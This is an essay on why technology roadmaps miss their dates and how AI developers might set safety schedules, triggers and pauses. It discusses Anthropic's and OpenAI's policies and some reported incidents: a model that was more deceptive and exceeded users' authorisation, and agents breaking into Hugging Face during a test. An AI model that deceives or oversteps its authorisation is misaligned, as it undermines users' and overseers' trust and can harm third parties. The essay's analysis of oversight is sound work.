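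Buehler and colleagues tested this on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses. An interviewer asked each student to predict three submission dates: a best estimate, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| Estimate | Average prediction | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
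| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a slip ratio of 1.6 against their best estimates. About half of them took longer than their own worst-case estimates. The true average was higher than 55.5 days, because that figure leaves out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later.

Students who expected to take longer still generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Roadmaps may be similar, in which case the order of their milestones is more reliable than the dates.

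The students in this experiment had no funder to impress and no new technology to invent, so neither can explain the bias. Large projects have also taken longer than planned. The railway across Canada took 14 years instead of the promised ten, and the Sydney Opera House took 16 instead of six. According to the research review in *Backward planning*, psychologists have since found the bias in many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

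Discussion among colleagues doesn't seem to help. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that Buehler later followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more optimistic than individuals. Many roadmaps come out of workshops, so the experts there may strengthen each other's optimism. This is a guess, because the study followed business students rather than physicists.

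People also explain away their past delays. Students in a later experiment tended to blame earlier failures on outside events that were unlikely to happen again. When the researchers had students connect their past experience with the new prediction, the bias disappeared. The Energy Department attributed its delays to technical difficulty and tight budgets. Both explanations were reasonable, but most long programmes run into at least one of these problems, so a realistic schedule should allow for them.

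The project to build a synthetic yeast genome is probably a case of the planning fallacy. In early 2017, its leaders predicted that they would finish within a year or two, although they had been completing about one chromosome a year and had ten left. At that pace they would have finished in 2027, and the last chromosome was ready in January 2025. The estimate based on past pace didn't account for several teams working in parallel, or for the work they had already done on the remaining chromosomes, but it was still much closer than the leaders' prediction.

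### Correcting a date with similar projects

Reference-class forecasting is a way to make planners use past results. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes it, the planner collects similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with that distribution.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Actual costs were on average 28 percent above the forecasts, and 45 percent above for railways. In 2004, Britain's transport department adopted corrections based on his work. Railway planners add 40 percent to an estimate for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

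These figures are for costs, but the method works for dates too. Suppose similar milestones had a median slip ratio of 2, and 80 percent had a ratio below 3. For a milestone that a roadmap places five years from now, the planner should allow ten years for an even chance of reaching it and 15 for an 80 percent chance.

The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring the special features of the new one, but only if the projects are broadly similar. This advice is hard to apply to a new technology, which has no clear reference class. For a quantum computer in 2002, a planner could have chosen earlier computer chips, whose density targets the industry mostly met, or fusion power, which was already decades late. Using chips would have left the 2012 goal almost unchanged, while using fusion would have moved it back by decades. A planner can therefore choose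 whichever class supports the date they already prefer.

This objection is a strong argument against a precise correction but a weaker one against any correction at all. Grouping milestones by the kind of work they need also helps. IBM's next processor had more in common with a chipmaker's next product than with the quantum goals for 2012, which required results that no laboratory had achieved. Treating a project as unique amounts to assuming a slip ratio of 1, so it is better to use both classes and report the range.

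### Targets set by need

Some roadmap dates are missed because nobody based them on expected progress. The Department of Energy's *Hydrogen Tour Fact Sheet* explains that fuel cells had to last 5,000 hours to meet buyers' expectations and "compete effectively with today's vehicles". Buyers' expectations are a good reason to set that target, but they aren't evidence that engineers could reach it by any particular year.

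A need-based target can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Japan missed its need-based 2010 target for the cost of solar power, but efficient plants met the next one by 2020. A need-based date is close to a random guess about progress, except that it rarely falls in the distant future, because politicians and programme managers usually need results sooner.

Need-based targets also become outdated when rivals improve. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) considers a hypothetical competitor to solar panels that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. If the cost of solar falls by about 10 percent a year, solar catches up in 11 years. If the competitor's cost also falls, by 3 percent a year, catching up takes almost 16 years, so solar would be five years late even though its own cost fell on schedule.

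Something similar happened to hydrogen cars. The department compared the fuel cell with the petrol engine, but by 2020 buyers who wanted a car with no exhaust fumes could choose a battery car, and people worldwide bought about two million that year. Even a fuel cell that met every target would have had to compete with battery cars, which the targets didn't account for.

### Missing complements and weak demand

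Many products are useless without something that another organisation has to provide, such as filling stations for cars or official approval for aircraft parts. Economists call these complements. A roadmap can be right about its technology but wrong about when people will use it, because the people who wrote it don't control the complements.

GAO reported that hydrogen production plants, filling stations and other infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars over several decades after 2015. So even if the programme had fully met its 2015 technology target, hydrogen cars would still have been far from widespread across the country in 2020. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each planned to spend $6 billion to $10 billion on fuel cell cars between 2006 and 2015, far more than the government's $1.2 billion, but developing cars didn't provide the filling stations they needed.

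Regulation can have a similar effect, as certification did for printed aircraft parts. A cheaper source can also remove demand, as cheap supplies from farmers did for the malaria drug made with yeast. That project would look fairly successful if judged only on its technical milestone.

Chipmakers had less trouble with complements because most suppliers expected to make money by meeting the shared roadmap's dates. The 450 mm wafer was an exception, and it supports this explanation because equipment makers expected to lose money on it.

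A lack of complements, such as filling stations, doesn't explain missed laboratory milestones, though. Hydrogen tanks were too heavy, bulky and expensive regardless of how many stations there were.

### Authors with something to gain

People who write roadmaps often need funding for the research they describe, and a funder is more likely to pay for a result due in ten years than in forty. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of large public construction projects may deliberately underestimate time and cost to win political approval. Roadmaps can also be biased unintentionally, because scientists who think a technology is hopeless seldom work on it or attend its roadmap workshops. A group of honest experts can therefore be more optimistic than the profession as a whole.

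O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that contributors to roadmaps have different interests and incentives, and that public roadmaps rarely state the limits of their data or analysis. Readers therefore have little chance to correct for the effects of those interests and incentives.

American nuclear power provides some evidence of bias. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of its cost were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Random errors would not all have been in the same direction for so long, but we can't tell how much of the error came from self-interest and how much from the planning fallacy, since both make forecasts too optimistic. Similarly, the 2009 robotics roadmap included a request for more research money, and its dates for driverless cars were much too early, but this doesn't show that the desire for funding led to the early dates.

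There is also good evidence that experts with a stake in a technology don't always exaggerate its progress. American solar companies expected far too little growth even though they were asking for government support. Sanders works at OpenAI, which is trying to build the kind of AI that he and Allyn-Feuer give a less than 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. The judges of the contest they entered put that chance at between 10 and 45 percent. Sanders's forecast is weak evidence about OpenAI as a whole, but it shows that an expert's employer doesn't determine the forecast.

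The people who write roadmaps differ in how much they lose if a date is wrong. A supplier of chipmaking machines needs an accurate date to plan its own products. An academic who helped write a roadmap in 2009 lost almost nothing when driverless cars failed to arrive in 2014, and may have received a research grant in the meantime.

### Funding that was cut or went elsewhere

A date usually assumes a certain budget, and the money doesn't always come. The hydrogen programme is the best-documented case. A performance table on the White House website shows that the department extended its schedule for making hydrogen from renewable sources because of reduced funding and projects that Congress had chosen. The cost of making hydrogen with the same energy as a gallon of petrol had fallen 25 percent in two years, from $5.88 in 2005 to $4.40 in 2007, just short of the $4.30 target. The extended schedule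 set targets of $3.80 by 2012, a further cut of only 14 percent in five years, and less than $3 by 2017.

Lack of money explains less of the wider programme's record. The Department of Energy told Congress that it had dedicated $1.2 billion to the hydrogen initiative from 2004 to 2008, as President Bush had promised. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydrogen and Fuel Cell Vehicle Research and Development (R&D)* shows that the department's main budget for hydrogen and fuel cell technology rose from $97 million in 2003 to $211 million in 2008. For 2009 the administration asked for only $146 million, 31 percent less, but it also asked for more money for a related vehicle programme, so the combined request fell by just 10 percent.

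Nearly a quarter of the initiative's early money went to projects largely outside its plan, which must have slowed some of the work. But GAO found that the department hadn't identified how much research funding it needed to reach its 2015 target. Without that figure, the programme's managers could blame almost any delay on Congress, and nobody can say how late the programme would have been with its full budget.

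Forecasts for AI also depend on spending, because much of the recent progress has come from using more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what would happen if computing power grew more slowly. In the model, AI that can do tasks that take a person a week arrives two years later than it otherwise would. If each increase in computing power also brings a smaller gain than the last, the delay is seven years. A planner would therefore need to know both how much companies will spend and how much progress that spending will bring.

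### How far a good trend can be wrong

Even an unbiased forecaster with a steady budget will miss many dates, because progress is irregular. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks have a standard deviation of σ and they accumulate, so a bad year moves all later costs up. A forecaster estimates the average change from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then roughly:

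error variance = σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term, τ, comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The second, τ² ÷ m, comes from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of the trend. The effect of a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast, but more data make the mistake smaller. The second term is larger than the first whenever the forecast covers more years than the data.

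For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data, with an average fall in cost of about 10 percent a year and a σ of 0.15. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100 ÷ 33), or about 0.29. Its square root is 0.54, so the cost could easily be 1.7 times the forecast, or the forecast divided by 1.7. With only five years of data, the variance would be more than twice as large.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, using only data from before each forecast date. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than the simple formula assumes. The table applies their corrected model to solar panels.

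| Years ahead | Central forecast (share of today's price) | 95% range | Chance that the price is half of today's or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 24–153% | 34% |
| 10 | 37% | 9–153% | 66% |
| 15 | 22% | 3–143% | 80% |

At 10 percent a year, the price should halve in about seven years. A roadmap that gives this as the date has only about a 50 percent chance of being right, even if its authors made no mistakes. To have an 80 percent chance, they would have to allow 15 years. We should therefore expect authors who place every milestone exactly on a trend like this one to get half their dates right.

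The model also helps explain why dates for computer chips were more reliable. Random shocks were about half as large as the average yearly fall in cost for transistors, but one and a half times as large for solar panels. A given shock delays a milestone less when costs are falling fast, because the industry makes up for it sooner.

Trends can also end, as the rise in chip clock speeds did. Farmer and Lafond's error estimates include some such breaks, but their sample favors technologies that improved. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone writing a nuclear roadmap in 1960 couldn't have known that nuclear electricity would be among those 13.

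The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though there is little data. If random shocks were the only problem, milestones would come early about as often as late. Most of the dated goals in the roadmaps came late, except those for solar power, so random shocks can't be the whole explanation.

Forecasters also have to choose which curve to extend. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues found no generally accepted best method and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. METR's first major study of AI time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used a simple exponential curve, which explained at least 96 percent of the variation. METR sensibly avoided more complicated curves because it had only 12 frontier models to fit them to. But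 a close fit to 12 past results is much weaker evidence than a record of successful forecasts, and more complicated curves could give very different dates.

### Why some dates are too late

The planning fallacy makes people leave out delays they can't foresee, so their dates are too early. Dates can also be too late, because a roadmap lists the methods known when it was written and leaves out discoveries no one foresaw. For example, the chip industry's 2001 roadmap left out immersion lithography, a way of printing chips through water that let manufacturers keep their existing light source.

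Forecasts are also often too pessimistic because forecasters mistake steady percentage growth for a fixed yearly increase. Suppose the world has 100 units of something and adds 30 in the next year. A forecaster who expects 30 more every year predicts 400 units after ten years. If the total grows by 30 percent a year, it reaches 1,379, more than three times as many. Both forecasts fit the first year equally well, and forecasters may choose the lower one because it looks more responsible.

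Feedback can keep growth going longer than forecasters expect. In solar power, lower prices increased sales, which lowered prices further, so a forecaster who estimated prices and sales separately would have underestimated progress in both.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting carbon emissions. Current forecasts may still be too low. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected data on 120 mature technologies and used it to forecast solar power. Their median forecast for 2050 is about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. They consider even the most aggressive scenarios from the UN's climate panel and the International Energy Agency too pessimistic.

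However, the forecast's 90 percent range for 2050 runs from 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours, a factor of 16. The upper and lower ends would require very different power grids. Even if the forecast is right about the direction of past errors, it may be of little help to someone who has to choose a date.

Much of that uncertainty is about when growth will slow. Many technologies spread along an S-curve, with adoption growing slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. In the early years an S-curve looks almost the same as unlimited growth, so the data give little information about where it will level off. Tankwa argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that the main problem is usually how people interpret these curves, not the curves themselves. A planner who has just learned that solar forecasts were too low could easily overestimate the growth of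 the next technology.

### Causes by case

The table lists a cause as documented if participants, auditors or later researchers identified it, and as inferred if it only fits what happened. The table omits additive manufacturing because those roadmaps set too few dates that could be missed.

| Case | Documented causes | Inferred causes |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen cars (late) | Targets set by need; several hard problems at once; no filling stations; diverted funding | Planning fallacy; competition from battery cars |
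| Malaria drug from yeast (late, then few buyers) | Cheaper plant-derived drug | Planning fallacy |
| Synthetic yeast genome (late) | New faults when teams combined chromosomes | Planning fallacy |
| Chip clock speeds (late) | Heat ended the trend | Too much weight on a few fast years |
| 450 mm wafers (late) | Equipment makers had little reason to pay for the research | Target set by the need to cut costs |
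| Quantum error correction (late) | Several abilities needed at once; change of method | No past trend to extend |
| Driverless cars (late) | None clearly established | Planning fallacy; authors seeking funding |
| Solar capacity (early) | Growth assumed too low; subsidies; Chinese factories; feedback between price and sales | Forecasters' wish to look cautious |
| AI mathematics scores (early) | None clearly established | Compounding growth; problems that computers can mark |

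## Using roadmaps to plan AI development

The US Energy Department's hydrogen programme couldn't delay battery cars until fuel cells were cheap, but an AI company can hold back its next model until its safeguards are ready, and a government can require this by law. Late safety work is therefore less dangerous if the people who write a roadmap decide in advance what has to wait for it.

### What to write beside each date

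An AI roadmap could give a target, a forecast and a commitment for the same milestone. The table shows an invented entry for a laboratory that wants to stop thieves from copying its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Outside testers with an ordinary employee's access fail to copy the weights in 30 days |
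| Target | January 2028 |
| Forecast | 50% chance by July 2028, 80% by July 2029 |
| Commitment | No training of models above an agreed capability threshold until the testers report this result |
| Who pays and acts | The laboratory reserves 40 engineers under its head of security |
| Who judges | A testing firm that the regulator chooses |
| Revision | Every six months, with the old entry and its score left in place |

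The engineers think the work will take 12 months from January 2027, which fits the target. In this example, similar projects had a median slip ratio of 1.5, and 80 percent had a ratio below 2.5, so the forecast gives a median of 18 months and an 80 percent chance of finishing within 30 months. The directors can see at once that they will probably miss the target. They can add engineers, simplify the design or accept that the next model will wait.

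The entry reserves staff because otherwise a safety team can lose its engineers to the next product launch while its deadline stays on the roadmap. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals.

An outside judge is necessary because companies have an interest in passing their own tests. Some outsiders already have the access they need. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff in 2026. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

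Researchers who study roadmapping also recommend planning for revision from the start. O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that nobody who commissions a roadmap can know how complicated the technology will be or how much the experts will disagree. They recommend planned reviews in which the organisers look for gaps in the chart, then change its scope or bring in other people. For example, the organisers of an AI roadmap might find twenty entries about what models will do and only two about how to detect a stolen model.

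*Technology Roadmapping for mission-led agile hardware development* (Pearson, Costley and colleagues, 2020) applies similar ideas to fusion power. Government programmes plan every step to avoid failure, and the international reactor ITER will take about 30 years from design to operation. Private fusion companies try to build, test and learn in short cycles, and the study produced a roadmap for one of them, Tokamak Energy. Costley worked at Tokamak Energy, and no fusion company had yet sold any power, so the paper is more a description of a promising method than evidence that it works.

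Short cycles suit AI, but learning from failures is a reasonable plan only if the failures stay small. If a fusion company's magnet fails, the company bears most of the loss, whereas an AI developer's failure can harm other companies. During a test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defended early, imperfect safety policies. It suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. But frequent revision makes scoring harder. Anthropic's safety policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, the last of them *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each edition of a roadmap should therefore include the old wording, the old date and the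 result.

### Choosing a readiness date

A laboratory needs its safeguards when a dangerous capability arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. Suppose that being ready early costs c a year, for staff and equipment that nobody needs yet, and being late costs L a year in harm. Let F(x) be the probability that the capability has arrived by date x. If the laboratory plans to be ready slightly later than x, it saves at a rate of c if the capability hasn't arrived and loses at a rate of L if it has. Waiting pays as long as c × (1 − F(x)) is larger than L × F(x). The expected cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

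F(x) = c ÷ (c + L)

If L equals c, the best date is the median. If L is nine times c, F(x) is 1/10, so the laboratory should be ready by the date at which the capability has a 10 percent chance of having arrived.

The next table assumes that being early costs $100 million a year, being late costs $900 million, and the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time between January 2027 and January 2037.

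| Ready by | Chance the capability has arrived | Expected cost of being early | Expected cost of being late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0% | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| January 2028 | 10% | $405 million | $45 million | $450 million |
| January 2030 | 30% | $245 million | $405 million | $650 million |
| January 2032 | 50% | $125 million | $1,125 million | $1,250 million |

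Planning for the median date leads to nearly three times as much loss as planning for the 10th percentile, while being ready a year before the best date increases the loss by only 11 percent. Forecasters usually report their median date, and a planner who uses it in a safety schedule is assuming that being a year late is no worse than being a year early.

The model treats the readiness date as certain, although safety projects slip too. It also assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a thief needs only one day to copy an AI model's weights, and the company can't undo the theft. This usually justifies an even earlier date. But safeguards built years ahead may protect against the wrong threat. The 10th percentile is also harder to estimate than the median, because forecasters rarely see enough early arrivals to check it.

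The biggest omission is that the company pays c, but much of L would fall on the public. If the company bears only a ninth of L, its share equals c and it will plan for the median. A government can correct this by setting the date itself or by making the company liable for more of the harm.

Anthropic has published dates both for when its systems might reach certain capabilities and for when it plans to meet its safety goals. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It gives no probability, but plausible dates of this kind are often near the early end of a forecaster's range. Anthropic expected to have finished most of its safety goals by then, but its largest security goal, a long list of improvements to its internal systems, is not due until 1 July 2027.

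### Acting on triggers

A laboratory can avoid some of this guesswork by tying its safeguards to a trigger, such as a test result, instead of a date. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development.

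In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and much of that work stopped until engineers had moved it to safer systems. OpenAI was right to act before it had proof that Astra was at the Critical level, because a trigger that depends on an uncertain test should be used this way.

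A trigger still has to leave time to act. If better security takes 18 months to build, a laboratory that starts when its model becomes dangerous will have to spend 18 months either unprotected or idle. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months, so the laboratory should start work when the horizon reaches about 7 hours. If it doubles every 196 days, the laboratory can wait until the horizon reaches about 24 hours. Setting a trigger therefore requires a forecast of the speed of progress, even if the plan names no dates.

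Anthropic found such margins hard to apply. Its first policy required a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods.

It is also hard to tell whether a vague trigger has been met. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers couldn't tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the output per researcher, and the company clarified in April that it meant progress. It had already said that ruling out that a model had reached an older, lower threshold was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

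A company also has a reason not to notice that it has crossed a threshold if the required safeguards are expensive. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. An outside tester has less to gain from overlooking a crossing. A fixed review date also helps, because somebody then has to check even if nobody has reported a crossing.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. In late September 2026, according to the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI described how to make a safety case for training a new model, as well as for deploying one, and was trying to put this into practice.

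OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safety reviews the company had in place by November. A model has to pass one review to move from research to use by employees, and another to be released to the public. On a roadmap, the date of each step is therefore a forecast of when the evidence will be good enough to pass the review. The weakness of this process is that OpenAI's own staff decide whether the evidence is sufficient, though a board committee supervises them.

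### The pledge to pause

The best-known trigger in AI was Anthropic's public promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that promise.

| Commitment | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
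|---|---|---|
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept |
| A responsible officer and confidential reporting by staff | Required | Kept |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Planned for more capable models | Changed to a recommendation for the whole industry |
| A case that the company has controlled the risks once a model can replace a junior researcher | Required | Dropped; a similar argument is recommended to the industry at a higher threshold |
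| A pause if safeguards aren't adequate | Promised, with an exception if rivals had weaker safeguards | Dropped |
| Public safety goals with dates, and regular risk reports | Not required | Added |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risks, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.

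Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, points out that it had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise.

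Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a real pause would have shown that the company considered the risks serious in a way a published report can't. The blogger thezvi is harsher, and argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

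The change turned a commitment into something closer to a forecast. Planners could once assume that an unprotected model would never appear, but now they have to estimate how likely Anthropic is to wait. Nine months after the change, Anthropic did wait six weeks, although no promise required it to. This is only mild evidence of good faith, because waiting a year while a rival moved ahead would be a harder test.

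### Scoring Anthropic's safety goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap follows several of the rules above. Outsiders can score it because it gives most goals a date and a level of confidence, and because Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has finished or changed.

| Goal | Set in 2026 | Due | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | 29 March | Met |
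| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Logged as done on 2 April | Met within a day |
| Publish policy proposals | 19 February | 1 July | Logged as done on 8 July | Met within a week |
| Components and costs of a highly secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May | 30 September | Missed (4.2) |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | 30 September | Met |
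| Systematic checks that training follows Claude's published principles | 19 February | 1 October | Partly done, then retired | Partly met |
| Automated search for weaknesses that matches paid outsiders | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | 6 October | Early (0.7), not yet due |

Six of the goals were due by December 2026. Anthropic met four of them on time or no more than a week late, a hit rate of 67 percent. IBM's early processors are a fairer comparison than the hydrogen programme, whose hit rate was 33 percent, because Anthropic's goals were less than eight months away and mostly under its own control.

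The missed goal shows why an archive is worth keeping. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September because it wanted the people involved to work on a more urgent security goal. The reason was sensible, and Anthropic published it. For completion on 30 September, the slip ratio is 1.0 against the date set in May, but 4.2 (181 days divided by 43) against the date set in April.

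Anthropic said it was "highly confident" about the first two goals in the table and had only moderate confidence in the last. Nobody can yet say whether that confidence was well judged, because there are so few goals and Anthropic gave its confidence in words rather than percentages.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met its goals. For the last goal, it built a system to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It compared the system with the best attempts by outsiders in a programme that pays for such discoveries. The system did better in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. This evidence is unusually specific, but the original goal also covered chemical weapons, and Anthropic itself decided that the comparison was sufficient.

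Some of the remaining goals would be hard to fail. Anthropic aims to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to propose one. It also aims to complete a "strong majority" of its security improvements by July, but outsiders can't check this without the full list of improvements.

### Pauses as schedule changes

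In 2026, several AI dates moved because companies decided to stop, although their engineers could have continued.

| When | Decision | What happened next, or what the company wanted first |
|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks | New tests and monitoring, then limited access |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | Stronger safeguards and evidence from smaller runs |
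| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More training on the same base model |
| November | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training to January | Better security and alignment |

The first decision followed failures that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* covers the August pause, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) covers the September pause. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised.

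A roadmap should record these delays separately, because they aren't forecasting errors in the usual sense. Suppose a laboratory sets a milestone 12 months ahead, pauses for six weeks and finishes after 15 months. The slip ratio is 1.25 with the pause and about 1.13 without it. Customers need the figure that includes the pause, while engineers need the one without it to plan their next project. Publishing only the lower figure would be risky, because managers could relabel ordinary delays as safety pauses. The two are often hard to tell apart anyway. Sam Altman described the cancelled Astra release as part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model.

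The effect of a pause on later dates depends on which work stops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay stopped all progress, and time horizons otherwise doubled every four months, time horizons on any later date would be about 21 percent shorter than without the delay. The real effect is probably smaller, since Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training one model.

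A delay repeated with each generation of models would matter more than a single delay. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. If each generation takes 120 days and depends on help from the last, development would slow to between 57 and 67 percent of its former pace. Anthropic's own voluntary wait of 14 days would slow it to about 90 percent.

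A pause improves readiness only if people use the time. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, so the start date is now a conditional forecast. Forecasters should say whether their dates for AI milestones assume more such pauses. Planners outside the company shouldn't count on them when choosing a readiness date.

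### Coordination and racing

If developers published a roadmap showing the order in which they expect AI to reach certain abilities, testers and regulators could prepare for each one, as suppliers did for each generation of chips. Testers need the notice because difficult tasks take months to write, and METR has already run short of them.

But chipmakers also treated their roadmap's dates as a schedule to beat, and their three-year cycle shortened to two years. Customers gained from faster chips, but an AI company trying to beat a rival to an automated researcher might save time by testing less. A public date also makes it more embarrassing to stop. An executive who has promised investors an automated researcher in March 2028 has more to lose from a pause in February 2028 than one who never named a date.

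Supporters of publication can reply that companies are already racing and are too close together to learn much from each other's dates. They can also reply that secrecy would hurt governments more than rivals, because governments have fewer ways to find out what is coming. Both replies are reasonable, but neither addresses the executive's embarrassment. A better compromise is for companies to publish capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, and to leave the dates to outside forecasters. Companies could still race to a threshold, but the first to reach it would have to put the required safeguards in place before going further.

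OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. It wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. The company said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind.

It would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the correct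 next word a probability of 1/16. A model that treats the word as a single piece has a perplexity of 16, while one that splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4, even though both predict the word equally well.

An outside tester could fix this by measuring every model's perplexity per letter on the same secret text. Perplexity would still not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step, as Pachocki also concedes. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published so far, because they come from its internal code.

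The companies disagree about enforcement. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block dangerous models. OpenAI's November proposal doesn't settle what governments should do. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards OpenAI proposed in September wouldn't automatically require licences or reviews before release. Critics of tighter rules worry that established companies would shape them to keep out competitors, which is a good reason to let somebody other than the largest developers set the thresholds.

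### Roadmaps for safety research and verification

Companies can race on safety milestones with much less risk. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, and Williams and Freund hope that other companies will follow. But some safety research also makes models more useful, since customers want software that follows instructions, so a race in that area could speed up releases. A race to build verification tools, which let outsiders check what a developer is doing, is less likely to have that effect.

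Verification also decides whether the conditional promises mean anything. Anthropic will delay under its current policy only if it has good evidence about its competitors' models or safeguards, and rivals have little reason to supply it. A roadmap for verification could list the missing tools in order:

- An outside tester reproduces a developer's capability score on a text the developer has never seen.
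- An inspector confirms within a week that a company has stopped a particular training run.
- A customer checks that an answer came from the model that the inspector approved.

Anthropic's prototype for checking which model produced an output is a step towards the third. It already runs on Anthropic's own systems, but outsiders would need a version that doesn't require them to trust the company.

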